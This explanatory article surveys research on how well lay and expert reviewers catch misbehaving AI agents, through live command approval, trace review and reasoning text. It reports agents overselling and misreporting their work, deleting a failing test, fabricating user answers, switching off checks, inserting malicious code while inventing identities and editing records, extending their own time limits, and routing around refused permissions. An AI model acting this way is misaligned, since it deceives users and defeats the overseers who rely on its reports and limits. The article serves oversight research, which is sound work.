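# Can lay reviewers detect a misbehaving AI agent, and what do they need to do it?

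## The reviewer's task and how to measure success

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or browsing websites. Companies and users often ask a person to approve those actions, check the finished work or grade the run as a whole. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Many of the people who review agents are lay reviewers, who judge an agent's work without specialist knowledge of its subject or of AI.

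One coding session from ordinary use illustrates the reviewer's task. An agent was updating a program's integration tests, the automated checks that a program's parts work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in the second sentence of its reasoning text, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It then reported "Integration Tests Converted" to the user, with a green tick and a count of sixteen tests converted in the file that had contained the deleted test. A user who read only the report would have had no reason to look further.

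The case comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions that the AI research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. The study covers overselling, in which the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. A language model read each session against a written rubric and marked a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, it found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Including milder cases, the rates were 14.7% for evasion and 34.7% for overselling.

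These rates do not describe coding agents in general. In Transluce's own sessions, the severe rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions included unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

A reviewer told to look for "misbehaviour" may be looking for an honest mistake, a persistent defect in the agent, an unauthorised action or a deliberate deception, and each requires different evidence.

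An honest mistake is an error for which the agent had some basis, such as a misread log or a partial result. Reviewers can find the error by comparing the work with the task. To judge whether it was honest, Transluce looks for that basis in the record instead of trying to determine what the agent believed. In one session, an agent put sixteen questions to its user through a broken tool, and every answer came back empty. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's, and it saved a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from. Under the rubric, this is fabrication rather than an honest mistake, whatever the agent may have believed, because the empty replies gave it no basis for any answer.

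A standing defect is a tendency that persists from run to run, such as declaring success when tests fail. Reviewers can establish it from behaviour alone, but they need more than one run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had an automated monitor read many runs of its cybersecurity tests, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. A person who reviews a single run can contribute only one observation to such a finding.

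To identify an unauthorised action, the reviewer compares what the agent did with what it had permission to do. AISI similarly defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves as a shortcut to a goal, and the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion is stricter than many people would expect. An agent that switches off a check has evaded it, even if it disclosed this, thought the check irrelevant or switched it back on afterwards, unless the user gave informed permission. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to establish intent, but does need some technical knowledge. For example, a layperson could hardly guess that the setting "HUSKY=0" turns off automatic checks on changes to a program.

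Deliberate deception does require a claim about intent, namely that the agent had the accurate information and acted to keep it from the user. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores each incident separately for deception and overreach. Of 44 incidents, 25 involved some of each, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The two scores are not fully separate, because overreach also depends on what the agent knew. In a progress report, METR (2026) measures it by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its bounds.

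An agent's intent can be unclear even when its conduct is dramatic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI still cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and not in a fictional exercise. Asking the agent does not reliably help either. In AISI's cheating study, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their reasoning text often did not mention it.

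The maintainer in the July incident refused the code without having to settle any of this, and most reviewers can work the same way. They can judge the agent's conduct by asking whether the report matches the record and whether the agent had permission, and a second reviewer can check their answers. An investigator with more evidence can decide later whether the agent was deceptive.

### Who reviews, and what they see

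The most common reviewer is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users pursue their own goals through the agent while also approving its steps and foreseeing the consequences. Companies and researchers may instead hire crowdworkers online, usually by the task, through a platform such as Prolific. Other reviewers are trained generalists, who have practised reviewing but have no special knowledge of the subject, and specialists, who know the subject. These categories depend on the task, so a surgeon who reviews a coding agent is a lay reviewer, and a user may be a layperson on one task and a specialist on the next.

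What reviewers see varies at least as much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code a coding agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, and notes that the effects of an action may never appear in the code. If an agent copies a password to an outside server while repairing a web page, the page will look fine. Even an expert reviewer therefore has little chance of catching many unauthorised actions from the finished product alone.

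The fuller alternative is the trace, the record of an agent's run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a software agent's trace as containing its tool calls, their inputs and results, and a running commentary, often with a summary at the end. Reasoning text may accompany it. This is a lot to read, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with it in real time. In some other procedures, the reviewer reads less and does more, such as questioning the agent or judging a debate between two AI systems.

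### The expertise gap

The expertise gap is the difference between what a reviewer knows and what they would need to know to judge the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this gap in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants, who could all write at least simple Python programs, each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning that the code broke a less obvious requirement but passed every check.

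Self-described beginners found and fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, though the direction is plausible. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success. Nobody in the study was a complete layperson, and people who cannot read code at all would presumably have done worse than the beginners, at least without help.

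Research on such help is called scalable oversight, and it covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions: Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively, and Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Scalable oversight includes better training and displays, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) judges these likely to be insufficient and looks to procedures that split a hard judgement into parts a person can check.

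An experiment can show that a method helps lay reviewers only if its participants know too little to check the AI's work themselves. Researchers therefore create this expertise gap on purpose, in a design called sandwiching. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as using an AI system that outperforms the unassisted participants but not specialists. The specialists can then supply the right answers, and the experimenters score everyone else against those answers.

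Participants who know some of the answers can spoil this design. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who talked with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. People who do this will look like capable overseers without catching any model error that they could not have spotted unaided.

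For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that crowdworkers would find hard and that the model answered correctly 75% of the time. Anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%, so an oversight method adds something only if it beats that figure. The simple methods in the paper showed no overall advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of more elaborate methods by Engels and colleagues, in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

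### Planting flaws

To score a reviewer, an experimenter has to know which runs are bad, and this is seldom certain with natural runs. Transluce's researchers found omissions hard to establish because proving that an agent never did something means checking the entire record. Without the full program, they also could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by planting flaws. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote theirs into the agent's code. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection spanning medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, includes both errors that models made unprompted and flaws that models inserted on request. Human experts reviewed the inserted flaws and sometimes rewrote them.

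Planting flaws has drawbacks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which leaves research disconnected from practice. A detection rate also depends on the choice of flaws as much as on the reviewers, because some flaws are easier to see. In the Python experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers.

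### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Suppose that a reviewer examines 100 runs, of which 20 are bad, and flags 21 of them.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Good runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are bad, here 20%. The hit rate is the share of bad runs that the reviewer flags, here 13 of 20, or 65%. The false alarm rate is the share of good runs that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, here 13 of 21, or about 62%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 85% (13 bad runs flagged and 72 good runs not flagged, out of 100).

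An accuracy of 85% is only five points better than the 80% a reviewer would score by approving every run unread. The comparison gets worse as bad runs become rarer. If only 2% of runs were bad and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 89.5%, compared with 98% for approving everything. Precision would drop to about 12%, so most of the follow-up work would go into good runs.

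A hit rate alone is misleading in the opposite direction, because a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands, some of which are planted threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats, and 35.2% of players caught every one. The 66.3% figure is labelled "accuracy" on the page, but it is a hit rate. About a third of sessions still ended with a negative score, after the game deducted points for approving threats and blocking safe commands.

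Reporting the hit rate and the false alarm rate together solves this problem. If a single number is needed, it can be the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The reviewer in the table scores 55 points on this measure, while someone who approves everything or flags everything scores zero. With only 20 bad runs, however, the 95% confidence interval around the 65% hit rate runs from roughly 43% to 82%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one.

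Reviewers' confidence can't replace a count of the defects they catch. In the Python experiment, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect.

A reviewer can correctly reject a bad run without understanding the flaw. They may object to a harmless oddity, for example, and never notice that the agent deleted a test. *FindTheFlaws* includes notes on the specific errors because most studies of scalable oversight have scored only the verdict, and a reviewer who is right by luck on one set of runs may well fail on the next. Counting a detection only when the reviewer points to the faulty step gives a lower but more trustworthy detection rate.

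## Reviewing an agent's actions, live and afterwards

A person can review an agent's actions at two points. In live approval, the agent asks for permission before it acts, so a refusal can prevent harm. In a later review, the reviewer can study the whole finished run, but some of the damage may be permanent. Most of the people tested in either role were programmers or other technology workers, and they still missed many of the faults.

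### Approving commands one at a time

The largest collection of live decisions comes from the scalex.dev browser game, whose August 2026 results cover 409,000 timed decisions. The average hit rate was 66.3%, but players behaved very differently. About 7% approved every command. About a third caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

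Players' success also depended on the kind of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Planting a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Displaying the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

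Players missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other command, approving it 64.7% of the time. An "npm run" command runs a script stored in one of the project's files, so the command's name doesn't show what the script does. In the game, this script sent data about the project to an outside server. Players approved it even though the script's text appeared in the agent's history, just above the approval prompt. The game contained three threats of this type, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

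Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 59% of requests to fetch software packages from the company's own internal server, and 43% of requests to stop whatever program was occupying a network port. They also refused 45% of requests to run "rm -rf dist/", which clears out old build files but begins with the same letters as the command that erases an entire disk. A lay reviewer who cannot read commands has little to judge them by except how alarming they look, and these refusals, together with the missed scripts, suggest that players often judged commands that way.

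For some commands, even an expert could not tell from the screen whether to approve. For example, 45.9% of players approved a request to display a settings file called ".zshrc". Some developers keep passwords in that file, so the risk depends on whether the user does.

The 66.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often people catch threats at work. The players chose to take part, and many may have come from Hacker News, a technology forum where the game attracted attention. Having to hurry probably lowered their hit rate, but knowing they were being tested and seeing threats in about 34% of the commands may have raised it. The comparison between kinds of threat is more useful than the overall score because all the players worked under similar conditions.

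### Approval fatigue

In practice, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Anthropic attributes some of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

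Approval fatigue can build up through ordinary use. Each request interrupts a user who is busy with the task. Nearly all the earlier requests were harmless, so the user gained nothing by reading them, and refusing one would have held up the work. The user starts approving requests by reflex and may then approve a dangerous one that looks much like the others.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened. If 98% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do push back on some things. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one as a matter of taste.

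An experiment that Anthropic describes in the later article provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

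Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm them, and the article gives no false alarm rate for them. Even so, their 13.6% is far below the game players' 66.3%. The two groups differed in several ways, but one obvious difference is that the players were looking for threats. If an organisation warns its reviewers before a test and makes a third of the items faulty, they may therefore score far better than they would in their normal work.

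Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses in this experiment, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The later decline in detection may not be due only to fatigue, because each tester saw just one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

OpenAI attributes users' approval of commands they don't fully understand to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving. These causes call for different remedies. Fewer prompts should help a tired reviewer, but they won't help someone understand what a command does.

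Many users have stopped answering individual approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. The Decoder, citing an Anthropic usage study, reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

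This isn't necessarily neglect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026, 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed.

In the same survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A person's general carefulness is therefore a poor guide to how they approve actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%).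 This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning reviewers about past incidents may therefore do little by itself, although the survey cannot show cause and effect. It also relied on developers' own accounts, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the least experienced tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the most experienced tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not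 just becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more and comment less. The median time between submission and review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of a longer queue rather than slower reading.

A visible failure may briefly restore attention. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could be much smaller than the results suggest. If the effect is real, planting an occasional fault would make reviewers more attentive only briefly.

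### Checking a finished run

Reviewing a finished run avoids the interruptions but can require a lot of reading. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes how five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was the names of two cities, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and a reviewer would have had to read 7,230 words to check their work in full.

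*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people handle such records and whether a better display helps. It reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web on a user's behalf. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots.

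In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent and return later. They could edit its plan or take over the browser. In one task, a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. This meant finding the price of each ticket, multiplying by four and subtracting the cost of the passes.

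Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The estimate is included in the cost of every visit, so any error in it is multiplied by four. A reader cannot tell from the final figure that one of its inputs was a guess.

The task contained other choices that participants could easily overlook. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers counted such default choices as errors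 only if a participant had asked for something else, so the wrong answers came from more basic faults.

The agent's log was sometimes wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, it recorded three items added to the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

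### Three ways to summarise a run

The participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries for their second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary gave the answer and a short account of how the agent reached it, with links from key phrases to screenshots. A list broke the task into requirements, such as "the train must run on a Friday", and ticked off those the agent had met. It also stated the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

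Participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct, and could open the full trace. For each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

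The hit rate minus the false alarm rate is 31 percentage points for the flowchart, 36 for the citations and 65 for the list. The order is the same by hit rate alone.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages are 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best design from the worst. Each design also had its own tasks, and the list's may have been easier. People using the list spent about two minutes longer on each task and consulted the full trace more often, which could account for some of the gain and would add to the review hours. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study and already knew the system.

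The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each used two interfaces, and the researchers balanced the order and tasks between them. One interface was close to the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. The other added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, contradicted by the evidence or unknown. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to review each one.

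The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = -0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18). But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85).

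The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. In this study, the list saved some time and made participants more confident in their wrong judgements, but it did not help them catch more errors.

One possible reason is that participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves. Repeating the task can reveal errors with either interface, so a display that helps hurried reviewers might show no benefit. The researchers also suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. They had prepared the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met received a tick.

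### Why a reasonable process hides a wrong step

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Their view of the process was reasonable. Finding the ticket prices, multiplying by the number of visits and comparing the total with the price of a pass is a good plan, and most people would do the same.

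The fault lies in how the agent carried out one of those steps. A box labelled "find youth ticket price" looks the same in a flowchart whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up, so a reviewer who approves the plan has checked only that the agent attempted the right steps. This may be why the flowchart, which focused most on process, had the lowest hit rate.

Evidence on the screen can give reviewers the same false assurance. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material for every criterion they had thought of. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. A reviewer can reach a firm verdict quickly on both checks. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an answer they already favour, may make the problem worse.

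Inspecting every step brings back the long trace that participants found overwhelming. Removing the process altogether does not work well either. Several participants found the list of requirements confusing because they couldn't see how its entries fitted together, and one went back through the whole run to make sense of it.

More checking helps only if a check could reveal the fault. In the Python experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 attempts. In 23, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because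 the balance should then be zero. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant.

### Monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Reviewers can also miss a wrong step when the agent's answer is right. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well coding agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group.

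That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its figures. The lead researcher, whom the primer calls Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result. A reviewer who checks only the answer will therefore approve some agents that got it right by luck.

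Passi and Singh call this kind of review post-hoc auditing and distinguish it from real-time monitoring, which happens while the agent is still working. Monitoring is harder because the reviewer must understand the record and decide whether to intervene before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing the reviewer a few signs that would reveal a serious problem, instead of everything the agent does.

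For example, in another task from Ryo's own work, the agent had to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in letting the agent continue.

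A second plot showed a leg's speed, with a dotted line at the threshold between stance and swing. Shaded areas marked when the fly was walking, because the two labels don't apply when it is standing still or grooming. Ryo could use this plot to see whether the agent was applying the rule to the right signal at the right times.

These plots could not reveal one kind of error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program still runs and the plots still look plausible. A reviewer who relies on a few signs also needs to know which faults those signs cannot reveal.

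The fieldwork shows how oversight can fail, but it does not measure how often. The reviewers were scientists who knew their subject, and they mostly examined runs after the agents had finished. Ryo's plots show what a useful monitoring display might contain, but not how well people perform with one. Still, a lay reviewer could probably learn that the two lines should alternate. Choosing and explaining this sign took expert knowledge, but a specialist could do that once for many reviewers.

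The third practice, steering, happens before the agent starts. The user limits which files and services it can reach, sets a budget for time or computing, and decides which actions require approval. The user may also revise the agent's plan, supply missing information or divide a large task into smaller ones. Good limits leave the reviewer with fewer things to catch. For example, an agent without access to a computer's passwords cannot copy them, even if the reviewer is too tired to check its requests carefully.

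Limits only help if the agent can't get around them. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When some of its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Refusing permission can fail in a similar way. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the original boundary. A reviewer who refuses a request therefore needs to see what the agent does next.

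Passi and Singh argue that stepping in is useful only if the reviewer knows what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, can see the relevant parts of its work, and has real control over it. In their view, companies often provide a stop button but neglect to give reviewers that knowledge and visibility. Lay reviewers are the least able to make up for what is missing.

### What to show a reviewer

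The evidence supports making live approval requests fewer and more informative. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends allowing low-risk actions automatically, always blocking some others and having the agent ask about the rest. A request should show what the action will change, where any data will go and whether the user can undo it. In the game, most players approved the dangerous script even though its text was visible above the prompt, so this information belongs in the request itself. Lay reviewers also need it in plain language, such as "Send a report about this project to an outside server" instead of "npm run analyze".

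Nobody has yet shown that such previews improve decisions. In the survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to passwords, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The paper leaves open whether previews would improve decisions or only increase confidence.

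A review of a finished run could reasonably start with the answer, the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and each entry should link to its evidence. Anything the agent looked for and did not find should be prominent, because participants in the second study particularly wanted this information and an ordinary list of actions tends to make it hard to find. In the aquarium task, the entry "youth ticket price: not found, estimated" would direct the reviewer to the weak point in an otherwise sensible calculation.

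Someone other than the agent should decide whether each requirement has been met. If the ticks only repeat the agent's account, its errors will be marked as correct, and the agent's reasoning text is not a dependable substitute for evidence. The full trace should also remain available. Eight of the twelve participants in the second study ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. On average they put the full trace first, although the twelve as a whole liked it least.

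These recommendations rest on very little data from lay reviewers. All participants in the three Magentic-UI studies worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before. The researchers tested one agent on questions with definite answers, and they prepared the summaries by hand. Software that produced these summaries automatically would make its own mistakes.

The samples are also too small to show which display is best. In the third study, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from -0.52 to 0.94, which allows for moderate harm as well as a large benefit. The interval for faster error finding includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it, starting at 0.01. An experiment would need roughly 300 independent judgements of wrong answers with each interface to distinguish reliably between hit rates of 54% and 65%, and this one had 24.

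## Reading an agent's reasoning and explanations

A trace records what an agent did but often does not show why. Developers try to supply the reasons with reasoning text or separately generated explanations. Both can help a reviewer find faults. In the session where a coding agent deleted a failing test, for example, the deletion appeared in the reasoning text but not in the report to the user. However, reasoning text and explanations can also make a faulty run look more convincing.

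Most participants in the experiments on this question were not specialists, so the results apply more readily to lay reviewers than results from experiments with programmers do. The systems are less representative of today's agents. Participants read a model's reasoning about single questions or watched small agents play games, which is very different from reviewing a modern coding agent's working session.

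### Planted errors in reasoning text

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios. Each scenario consisted of an image and a short text, and the reasoning ended in a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it intact and altered the rest in one of three ways. They removed an important premise or step (omission), made the reasoning conflict with itself (contradiction), or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text (hallucination).

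The readers were 800 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning text | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Subtracting the false alarm rate in the first row from the hit rates leaves about 54 percentage points for contradictions, 51 for invented details and only 24 for omissions. Some of the hits were probably lucky guesses, because readers did not have to say what the error was. They were also asked to consider whether there was an error, which an ordinary user might never do.

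Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but not to an omitted step. They may also have filled in the missing step themselves or thought it too obvious to mention. If so, the researchers acknowledge, some of the planted omissions were not really faults. Still, omissions were the most common error the researchers found in six models' own reasoning about such scenarios.

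Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People may have judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked its conclusion, though the study can't show which judgement came first.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. One version used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", another was neutral, and a third used confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged version, 47.0% with the neutral one and 40.5% with the confident one. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny, particularly of omissions.

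These three percentages probably include the sound reasoning, because their average (46%) is close to that of all four rows in the table (48%) and well below that of the three flawed rows (58%). If so, the confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some hits. It still changed people's verdicts without giving them new evidence.

### Whether reasoning text helps people judge an answer

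Everyone in that experiment saw some reasoning, so it cannot show whether people would have done better without any. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw only the answer. The study recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each of them eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

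Participants judged whether a model's answer to each problem was correct, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The paper's published scores imply the following rates.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Judgements correct |
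|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 54% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 48% | 35% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 45% | 24% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 60% |

Reasoning text improved overall accuracy by six points because participants accepted more of the right answers, though they caught no more of the wrong ones. The gain may be worthwhile for someone deciding whether to use an answer, but it doesn't help a reviewer find faults.

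The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, participants who saw the full reasoning text were just as accurate, because those who saw both sides caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Compared with seeing only the answer, the two-sided explanation raised the share of wrong answers caught from 47% to 53%. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gain is about six judgements and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also found that two-sided explanations helped most when participants thought they could not solve the problem, while reasoning text or its summary helped most when the problem was familiar. If that result holds up in a larger study, two-sided explanations would suit lay reviewers better.

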